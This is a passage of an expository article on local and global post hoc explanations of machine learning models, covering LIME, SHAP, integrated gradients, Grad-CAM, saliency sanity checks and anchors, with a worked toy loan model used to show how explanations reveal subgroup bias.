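# Local and global post hoc explanations of machine learning models, and how they are used together to find subgroup bias

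## What makes an explanation local or global

A post hoc explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves, and is produced after training without changing the model. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a bank's software refused a particular applicant, or the model's behaviour close to one input. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the inputs it is meant for. Lenders, hospitals and courts rely on models that nobody can understand by reading them, and people use both kinds of explanation to check whether such a model treats some part of the population differently from the rest.

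A model is a function that takes an input, such as the answers on a loan form, and returns an output, such as a score. A training algorithm, rather than a human designer, sets the model's parameters, adjusting them until the outputs fit past examples well enough. A neural network may have millions of these parameters. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box". The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box only because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

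### Explaining a model or building a readable one

One alternative to explaining a black-box model is to build a transparent one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) already treated transparency and post hoc explanation as competing notions, and Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for transparency. She recommends models with a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules, which makes them usable by the people who depend on them.

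She first argues that readable models usually lose little accuracy. For tables of meaningful features, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, and being able to read the results and repair the data brought larger gains. As an alternative to COMPAS, she offers a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS.

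The second argument is that an explanation can misdescribe the model. Many post hoc methods fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the predictions of the complex one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gets the model's prediction wrong on one input in ten, and its user may be unable to tell which inputs those are. Even a surrogate that always agrees with the model may compute its predictions differently, in which case it is not a faithful explanation. Suppose that a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate could match the predictions fairly well while relying on race, and its user could wrongly conclude that the model relies on race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted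 a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. She prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions".

A summary of predictions is still useful for finding bias. A model that never sees race can refuse one group far more often than another, and the summary will show this difference but not its cause. Rudin also claims that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect one would simply replace the model. That argument applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, while an explanation of one refusal has to match much less of the model's behavior.

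Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Defenders of post hoc methods mostly accept this advice but dispute how widely it applies. In *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a 2020 tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh advise building an interpretable model whenever one is accurate enough. But they add that complex models may be more accurate in some settings, and that some users have too little data to train their own model and can only use someone else's proprietary one. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the stronger claim that interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real-world problems.

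Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend these approximations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They point out that human experts often give explanations that do not match how they reached a judgment, and that others still rely on those explanations. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced its output.

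The two sides come close to taking each other's positions on spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. Rudin discusses a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which describes the equipment rather than the patient. She writes that even an explained black box would have exposed this fault. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations cannot reliably expose such faults.

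Even interpretable models still need explanations. According to *No silver bullet*, people who read the reasons for a prediction off such a model by hand can include arbitrarily many redundant features, so a program should compute the explanation. Rudin's argument is still strong when a lender is choosing a model for tabular data, but it is of little use to a regulator or an applicant who faces a model that somebody else has already built.

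### A loan model small enough to check

A model that fits on one line makes it possible to check any explanation against the truth. Suppose that a lender's model sees three yes/no features of each applicant: high income (*I*), a steady job history (*H*) and residence in a certain district (*P*). Each feature is 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the other half, independently of the other two, so all eight types of applicant are equally common. The loan model computes

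score = 1 + 4·*I*·(1 − *P*) + 2·*H*

and the lender approves every applicant with a score of 3 or more.

| Lives in district (*P*) | High income (*I*) | Steady job (*H*) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 3 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 5 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 7 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 1 | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | approve |
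| yes | yes | no | 1 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | approve |

The lender approves three of the four types of applicant outside the district and two inside it. Inside the district *P* is 1, which makes the middle term zero, so income does not affect the score. The gap in approvals comes from a single type, the applicant with a high income and no steady job, who scores 5 outside and 1 inside. Applicants with both a high income and a steady job also lose four points by living in the district, but they still reach the threshold, so a list of decisions would not show their loss.

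This is subgroup bias only in the descriptive sense that the model systematically treats one part of the population differently. Whether the difference is unfair depends on facts that the formula does not contain.

### A ball around one input, or the whole region

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a formal version of the local/global distinction, which generalises a definition from 2016 by Ribeiro and colleagues. Let *f* be the function that the black box computes and *A* some region of its inputs. Let *T* be a candidate description from a chosen class of readable models. Two quantities matter: *L*(*T*, *f*, *A*), the error that *T* makes in imitating *f* on *A*, and Ω(*T*), the complexity of *T*, such as its number of rules. Then *T* is an explanation of *f* on *A* if

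*L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) ≤ inf *L*(*T*′, *f*, *A*) + ε  and  Ω(*T*) ≤ κ.

The infimum is the lowest error that candidates *T*′ in the class can reach or approach, ε is a tolerance, and κ is a cap on complexity. For a global explanation, *A* is the task-relevant region, meaning all the inputs on which people intend to use the model. For a local explanation of the prediction for an input *x*\*, *A* is the ball of all inputs *x* whose distance *d*(*x*, *x*\*) is at most a radius *r*.

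The loan model shows how the choice of region affects an explanation. Let the distance between two applicants be the number of features on which they differ, and let the complexity of a rule be its number of conditions. For the refused applicant with a high income, no steady job and a home in the district, the ball of radius 1 contains four types of applicant, her own and the three that differ from it in one feature. The lender would still refuse her if her income were low, but would approve her if she had a steady job or lived outside the district. A rule with two conditions, "approve if the applicant has a steady job or lives outside the district", matches all four decisions.

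Across all eight types, the same rule fails only for the applicant outside the district who has neither a steady job nor a high income. An exact rule for the whole population needs three conditions: approve anyone who has a steady job, and anyone who has a high income and lives outside the district. If an explanation can use at most two conditions and must make no errors, this applicant's refusal has a local explanation but the model has no global one. Lakkaraju and colleagues likewise motivate local explanations by saying that a global one may be too complicated.

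The definition also allows other choices of *A*. At radius 3, the ball contains all eight types, so the local explanation becomes global. If *A* is the district, the single condition "has a steady job" reproduces every decision. This is a regional explanation, meaning one that holds for a defined part of the inputs. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) accordingly treats the range from local to global as an ordered scale.

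The definition has two weaknesses. It requires only that *T* come close to the best candidate in its class, so a poor *T* passes if every candidate is poor. It also covers only surrogates. A list of feature scores, a similar past case, or advice to find a steadier job does not predict anything by itself, but researchers count all of these as explanations. The tutorial's definition is loose enough to include them. It defines an explanation as an interpretable description of the model's behaviour that is both faithful and understandable, and a local explanation as one that describes that behaviour "in a target neighborhood".

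### From expert systems to nine families

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction between global and local explanations to earlier research on expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by people and often showed users those rules. Researchers in that field came to separate describing how a system works from justifying what it did. According to Dodge and colleagues, Wick and Thompson connected this separation to a taxonomy of global and local explanations. People may need global explanations while they are learning to use a system, but once they use it in practice, they tend to want justifications of particular cases.

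Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its end users, because they were little more than a trace of the program's steps. Their alternative used a separate problem-solving process to construct the explanation. This resembles a post hoc method, and it deliberately gives up the literal trace, a sacrifice Rudin objects to. The words "local" and "global" were associated with a user's stage of experience in the expert-system literature, but have since come to mark a region of the input space in the formal definition.

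By 2020 the field had enough methods to fill a long tutorial. Lakkaraju and colleagues sorted them into five local and four global families.

| Kind | Family | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Feature importances | a score for each feature's contribution to one prediction |
| Local | Rule based | conditions that suffice for the prediction |
| Local | Saliency maps | the parts of an input, often an image, that matter most to the prediction |
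| Local | Prototypes or examples | real or synthetic inputs that throw light on the model's behaviour |
| Local | Counterfactuals | the changes to an input that would reverse the decision |
| Global | Collection of local explanations | a small, varied selection from many local explanations |
| Global | Representation based | a test of whether the model's internal states track concepts people can name |
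| Global | Model distillation | a simpler model fitted to the black box's predictions |
| Global | Summaries of counterfactuals | the changes that would reverse decisions, group by group |

According to the tutorial, local explanations help to find biases in the neighbourhood of one case and to check whether the model made a single prediction for the right reasons. Global explanations help to find biases that persist across larger subgroups and to judge whether a model is fit for deployment. The presenters claim that the two are complementary because inspecting many local explanations by hand to detect a subgroup-wide bias is impractical.

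An auditor could inspect every type of case in the loan model, since there are only eight, but with thirty yes/no features there would be more than a billion. The refused applicant in the district can learn from a local explanation that her address counted against her, but not how many others it counted against. Still, the tutorial's argument is about the labour of inspecting cases, and it does not show that local explanations lack the information. The first of its global families even consists of local explanations that a program has collected and reduced to a smaller set. The slides present the claim without testing it, and later experiments on subgroup bias did the testing.

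### Disputes over the labels

The methods don't divide as neatly as such tables suggest. The NeurIPS abstract for the same tutorial, *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, groups them differently, into three families. One family combines feature scores and counterfactuals because both can work by perturbing the input. Another set of slides, Lakkaraju's *Explainable Machine Learning*, keeps the local/global split but leaves out rules and summaries of counterfactuals.

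In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten taxonomies and found each one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys disagreed about four of them. He particularly objected to dividing methods into intrinsic ones, which are part of the model, and post hoc ones, because "post hoc" means after the prediction for a local method and after training for a global one. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using the term only for methods applied after training without modifying the model.

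Søgaard keeps the local/global distinction but redefines it, calling a method global if it fits parameters of its own to a sample of data and local otherwise. This settles some unclear cases, but not all of them. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. Taken literally, the definition should make LIME global because of that fitting, but Søgaard lists it as local. He also concludes that local methods cannot be unfaithful, because they only read quantities off the model, which people can at worst misinterpret. This follows from a narrow sense of "faithful", in which a method is faithful when its fitted part makes no error, so a method that counts as faithful can still mislead its users.

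Other critics doubt that each method belongs in only one category. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) reviewed eleven papers and found that they often present overlapping categories as mutually exclusive. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) observes that several labels can be valid for a hybrid method, such as one that uses feature scores to guide a search for counterfactuals. It proposes recording each method's steps, and the evidence behind them, alongside the labels.

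None of these critics wants to drop the local/global distinction. Speith counts it among the few distinctions that recur in the papers he reviewed, and Zhong finds it useful for comparing techniques. It works best as a label for the claim an explanation makes, because it specifies the inputs on which others can check that claim, whatever procedure produced it. For example, the two-condition rule for the refused applicant is exact as a local claim but false as a global one.

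Local and global explanations also differ in how hard they are to find, and the global one is not always harder. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that consist of a small set of features which, once fixed, make the model's output largely predictable. A local explanation is such a set for one input, and a global explanation is a set that works across the input space. Under certain assumptions, including that the features vary independently, a greedy algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best global explanation, but no such guarantee is available for local ones.

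In practice, researchers have worked mostly on local explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which classifies methods for analysing tissue images, finds that most are post hoc and local. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* reports the same emphasis in language research and attributes it to single predictions being easier to inspect and validate.

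## Feature importance scores and saliency maps

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores are often shown as a saliency map, which highlights the important areas. Some methods compute the scores by changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes, which works on any model that an investigator can query. Others use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, and usually need access to the model's internals.

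### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random parts (greying out patches, for example), and run the black box on each copy.
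3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the black box's outputs on the copies. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Let *f* be the black box, *x* the original input, *z* an altered copy, and *z*′ a list of the parts that *z* still contains. LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*)·[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*),  with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

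*D* is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The penalty Ω is zero if *g* uses at most *K* features and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact solution is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the *K* features with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

The loan model shows how much depends on the width. Take the refused applicant with a high income, no steady job and a home in the district. There are only eight possible sets of answers, so a version of LIME that changes answers can use all of them instead of a random sample. Suppose that each answer that differs from hers cuts a copy's weight to a third. The best linear fit is then

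3.25 + 1·*I* + 2·*H* − 3·*P*.

If LIME is limited to two features, it drops income and keeps job history and district, the same two features that appear in the exact local rule for her case. With equal weights for all eight copies, the fit becomes 2 + 2·*I* + 2·*H* − 2·*P*, and income looks as important as the other two. As the width shrinks, the income coefficient approaches 0 and the district coefficient approaches −4, which are the true effects of changing only that one answer.

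Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by training readable classifiers of book and DVD reviews that relied on at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. They also used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

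The best-known experiment in the LIME paper used a classifier deliberately trained to pick up a spurious signal. It learned to distinguish wolves from huskies from 20 photos, with snow behind every wolf and no husky. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Next, 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

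The study had no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. Snow also suits LIME because it occupies patches that the method can highlight. But Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", since the tone belongs to the whole picture.

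### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction. In the first fit above, the linear model gives the applicant 1.25 points instead of her actual 1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed scores that always add up, called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. It treats the features as the players and divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among them.

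Let *F* be the set of all features and *v*(*S*) the output that one would expect from the model knowing only the features in *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In other words, reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output changes when feature *i* is revealed, and average that change over all possible orders.

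The average score in the loan model is 3, and the refused applicant scores 1, so the Shapley values of the applicant's features must add up to -2.

- **Job history: −1.** Learning that she has no steady job lowers the expected score by 1 in every order.
- **Income: +0.5.** If her income is revealed before her address, the expected score rises by 1, because half of all applicants with a high income live outside the district and gain 4 points from it. If her address comes first, her income changes nothing. Each happens in half of the orders.
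- **District: −1.5.** Her address lowers the expected score by 2 if her income is already known, and by 1 otherwise.

The total is 3 − 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, her actual score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it is also known as additivity.

But income has no effect on anyone's score in her district. It gets half a point only because the average includes orders in which her address is still unknown. A neighbour with a low income and no steady job also scores 1, and gets −0.5 for income, −1 for job history and −0.5 for the district. Moving out of the district would raise the first applicant's score by 4 points and leave the neighbour's unchanged, yet the district's SHAP value is negative for both. The SHAP values correctly compare each applicant with the average one, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if either of these two changed an answer.

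Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores plus a baseline must equal the model's output for the input being explained, which is called local accuracy. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression but obtains Shapley values by giving extra weight to copies of the input that keep almost all or almost none of its features.

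The theorem does not specify how to "remove" a feature, which determines *v*(*S*). An older method retrained the model without the feature. SHAP instead keeps the model and averages its output over the values that the removed features might take, given the values of the known ones. This average is hard to estimate, so in practice the calculation often assumes that the features are independent. The assumption makes no difference in the loan model, where the features are independent, but it matters when features overlap. Suppose that the lender also records a feature that the model ignores but that always matches job history. Under SHAP's original definition, the two features share the −1 equally, so the ignored feature gets −0.5. Under the independence assumption it gets zero, but the calculation runs the model on combinations of answers that no applicant has given. An auditor who finds a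 nonzero score for ethnicity therefore needs to know which version produced it before concluding that the model uses ethnicity.

### Saliency maps for images

The oldest gradient method for image classifiers, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), approximates the score *S* for a class near a given image as a linear function, *wᵀI* + *b*. Here *I* is the image and *w* is the derivative of *S* with respect to each pixel. The magnitude of *w* at a pixel sets that pixel's brightness on the saliency map. Computing *w* takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to calculate weight updates.

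A tiny change to a bright pixel in a saliency map would have a large effect on the score, but that pixel did not necessarily help produce the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though only *x* could have raised the output.

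Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′ that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here *F* is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of 0, *x* now gets a score of 1 for the flat function above. The scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property the paper calls completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

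With a black baseline, however, every black pixel scores exactly zero because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero, so a map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for maps multiplied by the input. The straight-line path also affects the result. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and offers four new sets of conditions that single the method out.

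Smilkov and colleagues tried to reduce the speckled noise in raw gradient maps. They found that a pixel's gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. The researchers judged the results by eye because they had no ground truth for what a map should look like. A cleaner map may be easier to read without being more faithful to the network, and they acknowledge that the speckles might reflect what the network does.

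Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps *Aᵏ*, grids that record where in the image the layer detected some pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get its weight αₖ, and then compute

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*Aᵏ*).

Grad-CAM produces a heat map of only 14 × 14 cells in the networks tested, which is then enlarged to cover the picture. To check the maps, the researchers masked patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.254, which was higher than for the older methods tested but still weak.

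Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a gender bias. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each, and it got 82% right on a separate test set. The heat maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding images of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same raised accuracy to 90%.

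This is an early example of local explanations leading researchers to a subgroup bias. A saliency map shows which pixels affected a score, but not which property of those pixels mattered, so a highlighted face could reflect gender, age or the absence of a surgical mask. The researchers also needed the pattern of errors and a count of the training images to establish that the property was gender.

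### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they therefore replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a large image classifier, and also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

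The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's parameters were randomized. Those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the parameters were random, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the outcome depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the researchers included the scores' signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

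In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted plausible parts of the digits. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any model or training. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" may mistake the outline for the model's reason for choosing that label.

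*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes the objection that the tests' results depend on the data. In the experiments behind that objection, guided backpropagation passed when the images combined several objects. Passing is weak evidence, since a map can change with the parameters and still be wrong about what they do. Failing on the data being audited is more informative, because an auditor cannot use a map to find a model's bias if the map would look the same for an untrained model.

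### Unstable and conflicting scores

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one breast cancer case, with 1,000 copies each time. Only three features appeared consistently in the top five, and even their order varied. More copies make the explanations more stable, but the number needed depends on the data. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested text classifiers and reports that, with fewer than 4,000 copies, slight changes in the number of copies produced very different explanations of film reviews.

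LIME's explanations also depend on the reference value that stands in for a missing part, such as grey or black for a patch of an image, and larger samples do not remove this variation. *GLIME* (2023) finds that different references lead LIME to different top features. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the overlap between the sets of top features stayed below 0.7, where 1 means identical. *Green LIME* (2025) still lists instability as the most frequent criticism of the method.

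Different methods also disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had met conflicting results. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and all but one thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers. The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and found frequent disagreement across several types of model. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

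The loan model helps to separate real conflicts from apparent ones. These are the scores for the same refused applicant, treating the formula as a smooth function where a method requires gradients:

| Method | Income | Job history | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, weight cut to a third per changed answer | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| LIME, equal weights | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| SHAP | +0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | +2 | −4 |
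| Integrated gradients from the average applicant | +0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline | +2 | 0 | −2 |

LIME gives job history a positive score and SHAP gives it a negative one, but the scores are consistent. LIME's +2 is how much having a steady job adds to the model's output. SHAP's −1 is the effect of the applicant lacking one, compared with the average applicant, who has a 50% chance of having one. Multiplying each coefficient in the top row by her answer minus the average gives exactly the SHAP values.

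The last row shows a more serious problem. The all-zero baseline represents an applicant outside the district with a low income and no steady job. The rejected applicant also has no steady job, so job history gets a score of zero, even though a steady job would have got her the loan. A developer who chose zero as the default baseline would never find this problem by checking the formula, because the formula is correct for the comparison it makes.

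Attributions can also differ because the models themselves differ. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula and trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error. In the formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than missed payments, with average SHAP values of 25 and 24. One neural network reversed the order, with 22.6 for credit use and 25.4 for missed payments. Li takes this as a reason not to trust any single explanation as an account of the data. The disagreement is less worrying for an audit, because the models may really rely on the two features to different degrees, and an auditor wants to know what one particular model does.

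### Testing attributions by removing features

A natural way to settle such conflicts is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. But models have rarely seen inputs with parts missing. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out patches unrelated to the tumour, which remains visible, the classifier labels the scan "healthy". LIME and SHAP rely on the same kind of masking, so this error affects their scores too.

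Sridhar and colleagues found the bias in several kinds of medical data, including tables and exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier remedies retrained or redesigned the model, whereas Sridhar and colleagues fit a small linear correction to its outputs so that its answers on masked inputs match its answers on complete ones. With the correction, LIME and SHAP picked out features in the brain scans that better sustained the original prediction. The correction needs little compute and no access to the model's internals. However, the scores now describe the corrected model, and the training pushes it towards the original answer even when the mask has hidden the tumour.

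Even with a perfect way to remove features, researchers would still have to choose a test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three common tests. Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. Comprehensiveness deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes sharply. Infidelity changes the input in various ways and measures the squared error between the predicted change in output, based on the scores, and the actual change. The paper proves that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

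Infidelity can even rank the same two explanations differently depending on which changes the test makes. In the loan model, the plain gradient is (0, 2, −4) and the first LIME fit is (1, 2, −3). If the test changes one of the applicant's answers at a time, the gradient's error is 0 and LIME's is 0.67. If it uses all eight combinations of answers equally often, the gradient's error is 4 and LIME's is 1.5, because the gradient is badly wrong when income and address change together. Someone advising the applicant on what to change would prefer the gradient, since she is likely to change one thing at a time.

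Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the notices US lenders must send to people they refuse, giving the principal reasons. They argue that the notice's purpose, its form and the law can justify some of the choices in a faithfulness test. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons by Shapley values and found that this setting supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. A lender that reports a good faithfulness score should therefore also report which test it used and why.

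### Attributions for language models

Language models make these problems harder because they produce long answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution's scores to predict the effects of real edits, and the model to have been trained on such edits. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effects of tiny changes rather than the deletion of a word, and perturbation methods fail the second. The paper proposes training the model on masked text from the start, which does not help explain models that have already been trained.

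Another difficulty is that each new token depends on both the prompt and the tokens the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the generated tokens in a graph, so that influence can pass from the prompt through the intermediate steps to the answer. This method improved on the plain scores in all 40 comparisons on questions that require several facts, by 11% on average, using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. The evaluation perturbed the prompt, so it has the weaknesses of such tests described above.

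Removing text can also have little effect, regardless of how good the attribution is, because the model can write plausible text from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compared methods for identifying which source sentences a model had drawn on when writing biographies. For this reason, deleting the identified sentences had a limited effect whichever method had chosen them.

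Researchers have also applied SHAP to features inside a language model rather than to the words of the prompt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP scores of 116 internal features with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features. The scores' correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 using a linear classifier and 0.28 using a small neural network. The scores did not correlate significantly with the direction of the effect in either case, while the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. An auditor could use these scores to shortlist features for closer study, but not to tell whether a feature helps or harms the people it applies to.

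## Rules, examples and counterfactuals for a single prediction

Rules, examples and counterfactuals explain a prediction by relating it to other inputs. They show which other people would get the same prediction and what would change it, which feature scores do not show.

### Anchors

In the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, which would mislead anyone who applied that weight to a review containing "not good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) addressed this weakness in LIME, their earlier method, by proposing rules that make clear when they apply. An anchor is a set of conditions, met by the input, under which the prediction almost always stays the same even if other features change. For this sentence, the anchor is that both "not" and "bad" are present.

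Let *f* be the model, *x* the input and *A* a rule that *x* satisfies. Let *z* be an input drawn at random from a distribution *D* of altered inputs, or of other rows when the data form a table. Then

precision(*A*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) given that *z* satisfies *A* ),  coverage(*A*) = P( *z* satisfies *A* ).

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the largest coverage is best. These are the possible rules for the refused loan applicant with a high income, no steady job and a home in the district:

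| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1 |
| high income | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| lives in the district | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no steady job | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| high income, lives in the district | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| high income, no steady job | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| lives in the district, no steady job | 1 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

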